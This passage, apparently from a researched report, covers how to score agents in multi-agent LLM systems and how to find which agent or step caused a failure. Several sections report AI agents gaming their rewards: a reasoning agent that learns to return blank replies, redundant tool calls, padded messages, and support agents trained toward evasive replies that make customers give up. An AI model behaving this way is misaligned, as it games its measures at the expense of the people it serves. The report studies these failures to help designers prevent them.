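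The clinic results are easier to judge because the goals were usually compatible. With better instructions, Opus 5 teams found suitable appointments for both patients in 95.3% of cases, so most of their earlier failures were avoidable, whichever patient the clinic prioritized.

### Do more capable models close the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than Opus 4.1, and the ethics gap between single agents and teams nearly closed on two tasks. It fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 on sepsis. On the recommender, the gap stayed at 0.142 because Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams by the same amount.

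The researchers found no general gap between single agents and teams with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-Mini, but this doesn't mean that the teams behaved well. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone, which left less room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-Mini's agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly, so the teams had trouble working together. The researchers also scored the GPT models against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Single agents and teams again differed in only some scenarios, most clearly on the bank's loans, where the difference was 1.4 points.

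Later results from Srinivasan and colleagues are less encouraging. Mythos Preview was the most capable model they tested but had by far the largest gap on sepsis. They studied only Claude models, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

One possible explanation is that a better model follows its instructions more closely, including the limits of its subtask. Srinivasan and colleagues note that this is often sensible, since an agent that goes beyond its task can also do damage. The fantasy-game experiment offers some indirect support. Older models changed the same files, and their changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Among the models Anthropic tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes.

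Team design also affects the size of the gap. Both studies of the software tasks included Opus 4.1. Its recommender gap was about 14 or 15 points each time, but its sepsis gap was 15 points in the first study and 5 in the second, where the teams were structured differently.

More capable models are better at some of the skills a team needs. When Anthropic gave groups of four agents hidden-profile tasks, groups based on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups based on the other models. But single agents improve too. On the shared budget, the Opus 5 team achieved more than twice as much of the possible value as the Sonnet 5 team, yet it trailed its coordinator by 34 points, while the Sonnet 5 team trailed its own by 20.

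## Should an agent be scored on its own part, on the final outcome or on its contribution?

Even when one agent is responsible for the refund, the designer still needs scores to distinguish good versions of that agent, and of the agents it supervises, from bad ones. The designer can score each agent on its own part, as the support company did with reply time, field count and accuracy. Another option is a shared reward, which gives every agent the same score for the final outcome. The designer can also score each agent on its contribution, meaning the difference it made to the outcome. Working out each agent's contribution is called credit assignment.

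### One score for everybody

Suppose all three support agents score 1 if the customer gets the $40 back and 0 if not. This meets the alignment condition, because an agent can raise its score only by improving the outcome. But the score is a poor measure of any one agent's work. In the earlier example, each stage at first succeeds nine times in ten. The sorting agent understands the customer in 90 of every 100 cases, but a later stage fails in about 17 of those, so the sorting agent scores 0 even though it did its job well.

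This noise grows with the number of agents. Suppose the outcome is the sum of n independent contributions, each varying by the same amount from run to run. Detecting a given improvement in one agent then takes about n times as many runs as it would if the agent worked alone. Wolpert and Tumer use the term "learnability" for how easily a learning program can improve a score. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that a shared reward usually has poor learnability in large groups.

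*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same difficulty in long runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 subagents through 1,500 steps. One message explaining why a plan won't work could save such a run, but under a shared reward it gets no more credit than a routine step.

Economists have a different objection to shared rewards. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström considered a team whose members divide what they produce, when nobody can observe how hard each one works. Suppose three partners share their income equally, and one of them can check a case at a personal cost of $2, which would add $3 to the income. That partner would receive only $1 of the gain, so they free-ride by skipping the check. Changing the shares doesn't help, because each partner would have to keep all the extra income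 they created, and three partners can't each keep all of it. Holmström showed that no rule for dividing the whole income solves the problem in this model. An outsider could solve it, for example by keeping the income whenever it fell below a target.

A designer can give every agent the full value of the outcome because a score, unlike money, doesn't have to be divided. An agent credited with the whole $3 and charged $2 for its tokens scores higher if it checks. Holmström's problem arises only if the designer splits the score among the agents and still charges each one for its own tokens or time.

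Zhang's survey uses "free-riding" more loosely, for a subagent that does almost nothing but receives the same credit as the others. This can happen even if the agent is not penalized for effort, because training reinforces whatever an agent did in successful runs, even if it did very little.

### Agents that stop contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this behaviour in ReMA, a method for training two agents to solve mathematics problems, in which one plans and the other reasons through the steps. Every turn by either agent receives the same credit, based on the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or repeated the plan, leaving the planning agent to do nearly all the work.

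To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero. The pair's score on one mathematics test was also lower after training, falling from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6%.

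The researchers trace much of the problem to the training formula, which averages the learning signal over the turns in a run. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn run but 1/4 in a four-turn run. If both runs reach the right answer, training therefore reinforces the choices in the shorter one more strongly, and lazy replies tend to make runs shorter. They also say that the formula penalises short runs less when they fail. This seems to be a mistake, because a larger weight should discourage a failed run more, so the formula favours short runs only when they succeed.

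Zhang, Li and colleagues removed the averaging and added each step's influence to its score. They also trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the new method averaged 58.4% on seven mathematics tests. ReMA's team, which shared a reward, averaged 52.0%, less than the 55.1% for one model trained alone. Restoring the averaging and leaving out the influence score each lowered the results on all four tests where the researchers tried it, so the shared reward was probably not the only cause of the laziness.

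Influence is itself an imperfect proxy for contribution, because an agent that misleads its partner also changes the next step. The new method should limit this problem by keeping the reward for a correct final answer in the score, but an agent could still gain some credit for being disruptive.

### Scoring each agent on its own part

A local metric is much less noisy than a shared reward and is available sooner, but it can teach agents unhelpful behavior. According to Zhang's survey, agents rewarded for successful tool calls make many redundant calls, and agents whose messages are scored by a judge write longer messages. An orchestrator rewarded for working in parallel may start subagents that do nothing useful.

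Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why a strong reward for a partial measure can be worse than a weak one. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying more for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of one task.

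A language model often has a limited number of steps. Suppose the writing agent has ten steps per case. Checking one sentence against the refund policy takes one step, and investigating the second payment takes six. If the company keeps the version of the agent with the highest accuracy, it may end up with one that spends all ten steps checking sentences.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another, so that strong rewards for the measured tasks can't draw effort away from the rest. The support company could give a separate agent its own steps for investigating payments, but it would still need a way to judge that agent's work.

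Local rewards can also serve as shaping rewards early in training. An orchestrator that never starts a subagent, for instance, can't discover that subagents help. Zhang's survey describes how Moonshot dealt with this when it trained Kimi K2.5:

r = r_performance + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

The first term rewards the result of the task, the second rewards dividing the work, and the third rewards subagents for finishing what they were given. Moonshot reports that it reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the orchestrator learned from the task result alone, but it hasn't published the schedule. Reducing the weights too early could leave the orchestrator unable to delegate, while reducing them too late gives it more time to learn to start pointless subagents. Zhang found no method that adjusts such weights automatically, and the designers set them by hand in every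 mixed reward the survey covers.

Designers can also make a local reward depend on the outcome. Two systems in the survey reward a tool call only if it contributes to a successful task, which removes most of the agent's benefit from making redundant calls.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A difference reward keeps the overall outcome as the goal but removes much of the noise. Let aᵢ be agent i's way of working and cᵢ a baseline to compare it with. The agent's score is:

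Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, others) − G(cᵢ, others)

Now suppose the agent changes from aᵢ to aᵢ′ while the others stay the same. The second term doesn't contain aᵢ, so it cancels:

Dᵢ(aᵢ′) − Dᵢ(aᵢ) = G(aᵢ′, others) − G(aᵢ, others)

The agent's score rises and falls with the overall outcome, by the same amount. This is more than the alignment condition requires, and it makes the system factored. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* gives the general result that a designer can subtract from G any term that doesn't depend on the agent's own choice.

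For the double charge, the obvious baseline of removing the agent altogether makes Dᵢ equal to G, the shared reward. Each of the three stages is necessary, so G would be zero if any agent were removed, and subtracting that zero changes nothing.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) runs into the same difficulty with teams in which one agent, the solver, writes the final answer. It scores the other agents by removing them and measuring how the result changes. Removing the solver would leave no answer to score, so the solver's reward combines the team's result with the result the solver gets alone.

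For the support agents, a better baseline replaces the agent being scored with a simple default. A default sorter could pass on the message without a label, a default extractor could send the whole account record, and a default writer could fill in a template. Suppose each default succeeds half the time. The sorting agent's baseline is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.405. If the agent stops asking its clarifying question, G falls from 0.729 to 0.486 and its difference reward falls from 0.324 to 0.081. The table shows the results when each agent makes its change alone.

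| Agent | Local score | Overall outcome G | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Improves (10 to 4 seconds) | 0.73 to 0.49 | 0.32 to 0.08 |
| Extraction | Improves (8 to 32 fields) | 0.73 to 0.57 | 0.32 to 0.16 |
| Writing | Improves (95% to 99% true) | 0.73 to 0.57 | 0.32 to 0.16 |

All three difference rewards fall, so none of the agents would gain by making the change.

The benefit also appears in a single case. If the writing agent would have failed whichever sorter the company used, both terms are zero and the sorting agent gets neither credit nor blame. Under the shared reward, the sorting agent would have scored the same as if it had misread the message.

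A difference reward is less useful for tracking an agent over time. A sorting agent that asks its question scores 0.32 when the other two agents work well, but only 0.20 once they have made their changes, because good sorting then achieves less.

Difference rewards also don't divide up the outcome. The three agents' initial scores add up to 0.97, although G is only 0.73. When agents are redundant, their scores can add up to too little. Two verifiers that would catch the same mistake both score zero, just as duplicated facts seem not to matter when a designer removes them one at a time.

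Shapley values, which come from game theory, do add up to the team's whole gain. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every order in which the team could replace its defaults with real agents. Each of the three support agents gets 0.20, which together account for the rise from 0.125 with three defaults to 0.729 with three real ones. But the average includes teams in which some of the other agents are still defaults. An agent could raise its Shapley value by working well with the defaults and badly with the real agents, so the alignment condition is no longer guaranteed.

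A difference reward, like any factored score, can't prevent the failures that arise when several agents change at once, or help agents move away from a poor joint choice.

### What to compare an agent with

Wolpert and Tumer call a difference reward with a fixed baseline the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also describes the Aristocrat utility, which compares G for the agent's actual choice with the average G over the choices it might have made. If the sorting agent asks its question half the time, the average G is 0.61, so asking scores +0.12 and not asking scores −0.12. A positive score means the choice was better than the agent's average. According to the paper, the Aristocrat utility is easier to learn from, but the fixed baseline is easier to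 compute.

In 2018, Foerster and colleagues used a similar average in COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients). They trained a separate network, called a critic, to estimate the outcome of each action an agent could take while the other agents' actions stayed fixed. COMA averages these estimates, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each action, and subtracts that average from the estimate for the action the agent took. The team tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit has a short list of possible actions.

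A language model can write too many different messages to list, but *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that a designer can sample some alternatives and evaluate each in one of two ways. One is to predict the result, as COMA's critic does. The other is to go back to the point where the agent wrote its message, substitute a different one and run the rest again. This is often possible with a team of software agents, though not with a robot in the physical world, if the designer has kept the full record.

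Rerunning the later stages each time an agent is replaced takes a lot of computation. Replacing each agent once requires three reruns in total in a chain of three agents and 1,225 in a chain of fifty, and the designer has to repeat each of them several times. Testing is also harder when agents act outside the system. A company can't send a real customer two different replies and observe both results, so it needs a test environment with a simulated customer, and the score then depends on how realistic that customer is.

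The baseline must also not depend on what the removed agent did in the current run, a requirement stated in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*. If a designer deletes the extraction agent's output but keeps a plan that the writing agent made after reading it, the baseline still contains some of the extraction agent's work, and the second term no longer cancels.

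Deleting an agent's message can distort the comparison even when the designer reruns everything correctly, because later agents receive an input they would rarely see in practice. *The Trace Is the State* shows that this shifts the credit for every alternative at that point by the same amount, so the designer can still tell which message was best. But the shift differs from one point to the next, so it can make one agent look more valuable than another.

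The same is true of a simple replacement. If the default sorter succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%, the sorting agent's difference reward would be 0.08, a quarter of what the other two get, even though its work hadn't changed. Asking the question would still score better than dropping it. Either baseline would work for training the agent, but to decide whether the agent is worth its cost, the company should compare it with whatever would actually replace it.

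Some decisions have no obvious baseline to compare them with. An orchestrator that starts a new subagent changes who is on the team, and Zhang argues that a single final reward can't establish whether starting it was a good choice. Researchers also rarely assign credit to individual messages, and only one of the 84 works in the survey explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular message.

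### Local scores learned from the outcome

OPTIMAS, a method by Wu and colleagues, trains a local reward for each component to predict which outputs will lead to a better final result. It tries to optimize for that result while keeping the scores easy to compute.

To collect training data, the method runs the system up to one component and samples two outputs from that component. It then runs the rest of the system repeatedly from each output to estimate its average final score, and labels the output with the higher average as preferred. A language model with a separate scoring layer for each component learns from these pairs to score preferred outputs higher. The model can then score a new output without running the rest of the system.

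The method then picks a component at random and tunes it to raise its local reward. It can rewrite a prompt, choose a different model, change a setting such as the number of documents to retrieve, or train the component's weights. It tests the new version in the full system and keeps it only if the global score rises on a small validation set. After each accepted change, it updates the local rewards with new pairs.

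Wu and colleagues tested the method on five systems and gave it roughly as many full-system runs as the two main rival methods, TextGrad and DSPy.

| System | Before tuning | Best rival method | OPTIMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Multi-step questions | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
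| Programming | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

The reported average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline isn't always measured against the highest competing score. The average includes a 14.3% gain for product recommendation, which is measured against the untuned system, although one rival scored slightly higher than that system. The programming gain is measured against the best rival, although the untuned system scored higher than that rival. Using the highest competing score each time gives an average of about 10.6%.

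Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The recommendation test had 99 cases, so the improvement over the untuned system is about three more correct recommendations. But of the methods tested on all five systems, only OPTIMAS improved every one. DSPy raised the score on multi-step questions by 11 points but lowered the product recommendation score by 3.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues tuned one component in each of two systems, using local rewards of varying quality. The better a local reward predicted the final result, the more the whole system improved. This is good evidence for the central idea because the component and the task stayed the same.

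The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee the best joint configuration, and it also rests on strong assumptions. Each component must have a single best configuration when the others are fixed, and tuning must find it. The proof assumes that local rewards rank outputs correctly, but in the experiments they ranked between 65% and 91% of pairs correctly, depending on the system.

The final check on the global score catches only some of these errors. The validation set had only 20 cases. If each case is scored right or wrong, one extra correct answer raises the score by five points, so the method could accept a harmful change by luck.

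### Looking for local successes that do harm

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASPO*, tune the instructions of each agent in a team without needing any correct answers. A language model reads records of one agent's work and proposes new instructions. A judge then compares the results under the new and old instructions in three places: the agent's own output, the outputs of the agents that read it next, and the team's final answer. For each question, the score is:

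R = 0.4 × local + 0.4 × next agents + 0.2 × final

Each part is 1 if the judge prefers the new result and 0 if not. If several agents read the output, the middle part is the share of them whose own output improved. The method averages R over ten questions.

Suppose one version of the extraction agent's instructions improves its own output on nine of the ten questions, but improves the next agent's output and the final answer on only three, for a score of 0.54. A second version improves the agent's own output on four questions and the later results on eight, for a score of 0.64. The second version is selected, although a score based only on the agent's own output would have favored the first.

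The score doesn't fully meet the alignment condition because 40% of it is local. Instructions that improve ten local outputs and four later results also score 0.64, which beats the 0.58 for instructions that improve four local outputs and seven later results. Even so, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the team did best with a fairly low weight on the final answer, possibly because one agent's instructions often have little visible effect on that answer, which makes that part of the score noisy.

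The method also collects what the paper calls misalignment cases, which are questions where the agent's own output improved but the output of any agent that reads it next, or the final answer, did not. It gives up to three of these cases to the model that writes the instructions when that model makes its next proposals. A final answer that was already correct and stayed the same also counts as "not improved", so the share of misalignment cases is not a failure rate.

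Wang, Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of team, both based on the small model Qwen3-8B, on six sets of mathematics, science and programming questions. The sequential team's average score rose from 65.3% to 70.4% and the hierarchical team's rose from 68.3% to 71.1%, with no decline for either team on any set.

They also applied two earlier methods, TPE and SPO, which they class as tuning each agent separately. Both methods raised the average for both teams, but 7 of the 24 individual results were lower than before tuning, while 16 were higher and 1 was unchanged. The largest drop was on algebra problems, where SPO lowered the sequential team's score from 83.5% to 81.1%. So improving each agent's instructions separately can make a team perform worse, though in this experiment it more often helped.

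TPE and SPO also search for new instructions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score. A cleaner test kept MASPO's search but used only the local part of the score. The sequential team then averaged 67.8%, improving on the untuned team by roughly half as much as it did with the full method.

The evidence that the misalignment cases help is weaker. Without them, the average fell from 70.4% to 69.7%, but this was entirely due to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the other five sets together, the team did slightly better without the misalignment cases.

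### When the outcome measure is wrong

All of these methods need a correct measure of the overall outcome, G. If G is wrong, a shared reward gives every agent the wrong goal, and a difference reward measures each agent's contribution to that goal.

In OPTIMAS, for example, the global score for multi-step questions was F1, which measures how well the words of an answer match those of a reference answer and penalises extra words. The local reward for the agent that wrote the answers learned to score short ones higher, and tuning produced a prompt that explicitly limited their length. By that standard, the method worked as intended, but F1 doesn't account for whether readers would have liked a sentence of explanation.

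*MASPO* relies on a judge model's assessments for tuning. The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro both to write instructions and to judge the results. When Qwen3-8B was used for both, the sequential team's average gain fell from 5.1 points to 2.4, and the team scored slightly lower on one mathematics set than it had without tuning. Worse instructions may explain some of the drop, but a less reliable judge probably contributed too.

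Companies face the same problem when they pay for outcomes. A vendor that charges for each resolved case has a better incentive than one that charges for each conversation, since the second earns more when customers have to come back. But that incentive depends on what counts as resolved, and Intercom's billing rules can count a case as resolved when the customer doesn't reply to an answer.

Suppose a vendor earns $1 per resolution and can offer a company with 1,000 customers either of two support systems. The first solves 700 cases and passes the other 300 to people, so the vendor earns $700. The second solves 650 and never hands over a case. Of the 350 customers it fails, 100 complain and 250 give up silently. If those 250 count as resolutions, the vendor earns $900, although the system helped 50 fewer customers and nobody else helped the rest.

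Better credit assignment inside the second system would make this worse. If an agent's evasive reply leads a customer to give up, the agent correctly receives a higher difference reward, because the case would not have counted as resolved without that reply. Training on this reward therefore teaches the agent to be evasive.

The company could pay only after the refund has reached the customer's account, which would remove most of the benefit of silence. But the vendor would then have to wait days for each score, which would slow learning. If no good measure is available, Holmström and Milgrom's argument supports rewarding high scores on the poor one less strongly. For example, the company could require a reasonable minimum resolution rate and choose among the versions that meet it by reading a sample of their conversations, instead of keeping whichever version has the highest rate.

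## How can a designer find out that good numbers hide a bad result, and what caused it?

Somebody has to look at the customer's situation after the agents have finished, because a dashboard that stops at the last handoff can't show whether the customer who was charged twice got the $40 back. The company could check whether the customer contacts it again about the same charge, by any channel, and whether the refund has reached the card after ten working days. The equivalent check for agents that write reports is whether anyone used the report, and for agents that write software it might be whether the new code is still in the program a month later.

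These measures miss some failures too. Counting repeat contacts leaves out customers who give up, and people sometimes use a bad report because they have no other. Surveys depend on who answers. Suppose a company asks 100 randomly chosen customers who went silent whether their problem is solved. If 60 reply and 45 of them say yes, the share of the 100 whose problem is solved could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on the 40 who didn't reply. A payment record is better evidence where one exists, because it doesn't depend on replies.

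Customers' results arrive late, so a company still needs faster measures for daily decisions, but it can use the late results to test those measures. For example, it can randomly assign customers to a sorting agent that asks a clarifying question or to one that doesn't, then compare how many problems are still solved a week later. This tests the alignment condition directly for that one change. Simply comparing quick replies with slow ones would be misleading, because easy cases tend to get both quick replies and good outcomes.

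### Metrics in pairs

A designer can also pair each local metric with a second metric that gets worse if an agent improves the first in an unhelpful way. The table shows this approach for the double charge.

| Part of the system | Current metric | Paired metric | What the pair shows here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting agent | Reply time | Share of cases that a later agent has to sort again | Nothing, because the later agents accept "billing question" |
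| Extraction agent | Number of fields | Share of replies that overlook a needed fact in the extract | The reply overlooks the two payments |
| Writing agent | Share of true sentences | Share of replies that deal with the customer's request | The reply doesn't deal with the $40 |
| Whole system | None | Share of refunds owed that reach the customer | No refund has arrived |

Each measure in a pair can reveal a problem that the other misses. An extraction agent could ensure that the reply overlooks nothing in the extract by returning almost nothing, but the low field count would reveal the problem.

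A pair of measures still covers only what somebody thought to measure. The sorting agent's pair gives no warning because the later agents have no reason to question its label. Even the measure for the whole system works only if somebody knows in advance that customers may be owed refunds.

### Reading whole cases

Reviewers can find unexpected failures by reading a random sample of cases from the customer's first message to the final state of the account. If 5% of cases fail in a way nobody anticipated, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Estimating how common the failure is takes a larger sample. With 200 cases, the margin of error on a 5% rate is about three percentage points. Reviewers should read the customer's words and the payment record before the agents' reports, because a confidently worded report can mislead them just as it misleads a verifier.

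Since this work is expensive, a company may want software to choose the cases. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested detectors on customer-service runs, mostly by single agents. Their detector scores each run by how much the model's internal numerical state at each step differs from its state during successful runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, it scored the failed one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 72% for ranking runs by their number of steps. A language-model judge called 99% of runs failures and did no better than guessing.

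Even the best of these detectors would raise many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the company accepts alerts on 10% of the successful ones, the detector would flag about 32 failures and 95 successful runs, so only about a quarter of its alerts would be real failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the detector to rank runs for human review. The company would still need a random sample to find the 18 or so failures that the detector missed and to estimate how common failures are.

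### Local errors and final outcomes

Reviewers who read whole cases will notice many small errors, but *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) gives good reasons not to use the number of errors as a measure of the result. The paper examines 1,828 traces from nine combinations of a multi-agent system and a benchmark. Of the 258 successful runs, 54.3% contained at least one local error. Of the 1,570 failed runs, 24.8% contained no error of the kind the paper counts.

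They counted only errors that did not decide the outcome alone, such as a failed download that another agent worked around. A failed run with no counted errors may therefore contain a fatal mistake that the definition excludes. An AI judge identified the errors, and two people who checked 45 of the traces found 21 errors it had missed. So the 24.8% is not the share of failures in which every agent did its job well.

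The agents mostly used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer ones may make fewer errors. The percentages also depend on the mix of systems. One web-browsing system supplied 680 of the traces, and only 71 of its runs succeeded.

Agents corrected or worked around about 35% of their own errors. An orchestrator stepped in for 9.8% of errors, and other agents repaired 1.4%. Many of the rest were trivial, but 17.6% of all errors went unrepaired into later work. These made up a larger share of the errors in successful runs (23%) than in failed runs (17%), so even an uncorrected error is weak evidence that a run will fail.

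### Repairing one error and running the rest again

Huang and colleagues used a replay test to find out whether an error mattered. They restored a system to its state just before the error, replaced the faulty step with a correction, and let the agents continue. They also replayed each run with the faulty step unchanged, because a language model may succeed on a second attempt by chance. They did this for 50 failed and 50 successful runs in each of seven combinations. The table shows how often the failed runs succeeded on replay.

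| System and task | Step unchanged | Error repaired |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, general knowledge | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| ChatDev, general knowledge | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The largest gain from repairing an error was 46.2 percentage points. In the last three rows, the researchers could not distinguish the gain from chance.

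The unchanged replays are essential to this test because they show how often a failed run succeeds by chance. In school mathematics, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded without any repair. A designer who repairs an error and checks only that the next run succeeds may therefore be crediting the repair with a success that came by chance. Successful runs can also fail by chance. When replayed unchanged, Magentic-One's successful runs succeeded again only 36.7% of the time.

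The large gains are surprising because the AI judge, after reading the trace, had classified these errors as not deciding the outcome. The replays suggest that it was often wrong. Part of the gain may also come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the corrections and was probably stronger than the models running the agents. It had instructions to fix only the one error, but in a multiple-choice question a corrected step can easily give away the answer.

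### Changing one thing at a time

A replay can show that a step mattered without showing why the agent took it. The useless reply about the $40 could come from a wrong objective, a weak model or poor coordination. A designer can tell these causes apart by changing one, keeping the others the same and rerunning the same cases.

The company could test the objective by telling the writing agent that a case is finished only when the customer has the money, and by choosing between versions of the agent on that basis. It could test the model by keeping the original instructions and switching to a stronger model. It could test coordination by keeping the original instructions and model and forwarding the customer's own message at every handoff. In all three tests, at least one agent needs a tool for approving refunds, or every version will fail.

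These tests need more cases than a designer might expect. In the earlier example, restoring the clarifying question raised the share of solved cases from 29% to 44%. The company would need about 160 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Some changes work only in combination, as when two agents have to switch to a new file format together. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight versions, including the original.

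A road-choice experiment shows how much a change in communication can do by itself. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, 50 agents based on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. The travel time in minutes on a road was:

t = 20 + 80 × (share of agents on that road)

If the agents split evenly between the roads, every journey took 60 minutes. Each agent knew its own recent travel times and received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. The average journey took 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers were expected to follow the tip and might congest that road. The average rose to 95 minutes, although the model and the stated objective were the same.

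The warning made about 96% of the agents avoid the recommended road and crowd onto the other one. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes and could have cut this to 26.4 if it alone had switched. The agents rarely switched, and continuing the runs to 100 rounds made no difference.

In this game the alignment condition holds, because any switch that shortens an agent's own journey also spreads traffic more evenly across the roads and lowers the average travel time. A designer who saw only the 95 minutes might still have blamed the agents for pursuing their own travel times and given them a new objective, which would not have addressed the cause.

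The same warning added only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the researchers turned on GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, its average under the warning was 70 to 75 minutes. GPT-6 Luna with its default reasoning took about 92 minutes with the tip alone, so deleting the warning would not have helped. The delay came from how a particular model responded to a particular message, so a designer who tested only one of the two could miss the cause.

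Ezaki and colleagues also had people share the roads with agents under the warning. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the average journey took 71 minutes, but people averaged 44 minutes and agents averaged 80. If each agent had been choosing a route for a customer, the overall average would have hidden how badly those customers did. A company should therefore track its results for users by type of customer as well as overall.

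### Comparing the team with a single agent

Another useful comparison is with a single agent that does the whole task using the same model and tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, which differed in whether they had an orchestrator and whether the agents could talk to one another. The study tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, and kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same.

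Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change from using a team instead of a single agent was close to zero, but results differed widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% on average and a team with an orchestrator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the video game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8% and a team whose members worked separately scored 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%.

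The researchers' examples help explain the difference. For a financial question, one agent can read news while another reads company filings, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts an object by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the materials, although any agent could have seen both at once. The team used much of its budget on messages about a three-step task.

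Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45%, because a higher score left less room for improvement and the messages still added overhead. The threshold is only a rough guide. On a set of office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, but a team whose members debated still did better, at 66.4%. On computer-administration tasks, a single agent scored only 34.4%, but adding an orchestrator and a team lowered the score to 27.8%. How well a task can be divided among agents seems to matter at least as much as its difficulty.

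The equal budget makes the comparison fair but may understate what teams can do, since companies often use a team so they can devote more resources to a problem. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

For the double charge, the company could give a single agent the customer's message, the account and a tool for approving refunds. If this agent refunds the $40 and the team doesn't, even with the same tool, the model is good enough and the fault probably lies in how the company divided the work. If the single agent also fails, better handoffs probably aren't the main fix.

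### Naming the agent and step at fault

Once a designer knows that a team of agents has failed, the next step is to find where in the run it went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When dataset from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts identified the agent and step responsible for each failure. They looked for decisive errors, those whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and chose the earliest.

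The experts spent about 84 hours labeling and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

Later methods do better on the same dataset, which covers software-assembled teams and a hand-built system. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how later steps depend on earlier ones, identified the right agent in 68.0% of failures in the software-assembled teams and 73.0% in the hand-built system, and the right step in 46.0% and 29.1%. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which learns from a language model's internal states, identified the right step in 45.4% and 33.3%. The best published figures that Naagarajan and Streif cite are 52% and 28%. Even the best of these methods picks the wrong step in about two thirds of the hand-built system's failures.

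Accuracy is much higher in tests where researchers plant an error in a run. Jin and colleagues found the right step in 91.4% of these cases. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found it in 90.9%, but in only 27.1% of one set of natural failures. Their method compares the wording of the steps, and it still found 86.8% of the planted errors when they hid the task and the content words. Planted errors may therefore leave traces in the form of the text that natural errors don't, so an accuracy figure from planted errors alone is weak evidence that a method will find natural ones.

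These tools can still save some reading. On another set of natural failures, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' tool ranked most suspicious included the one at fault 77.8% of the time. The runs averaged about nine steps, and three steps chosen at random would have included the faulty one 35% of the time. A person could check those three steps first and then use replay to test whether correcting any of them changes the result.

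Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step where it went wrong, but less informative. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a GPT-4o judge named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's failures but the right step in 6.9%. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason. An engineer who rewrote that agent's instructions on the judge's advice might well change something that hadn't caused the failure.

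### When each agent did what it was asked

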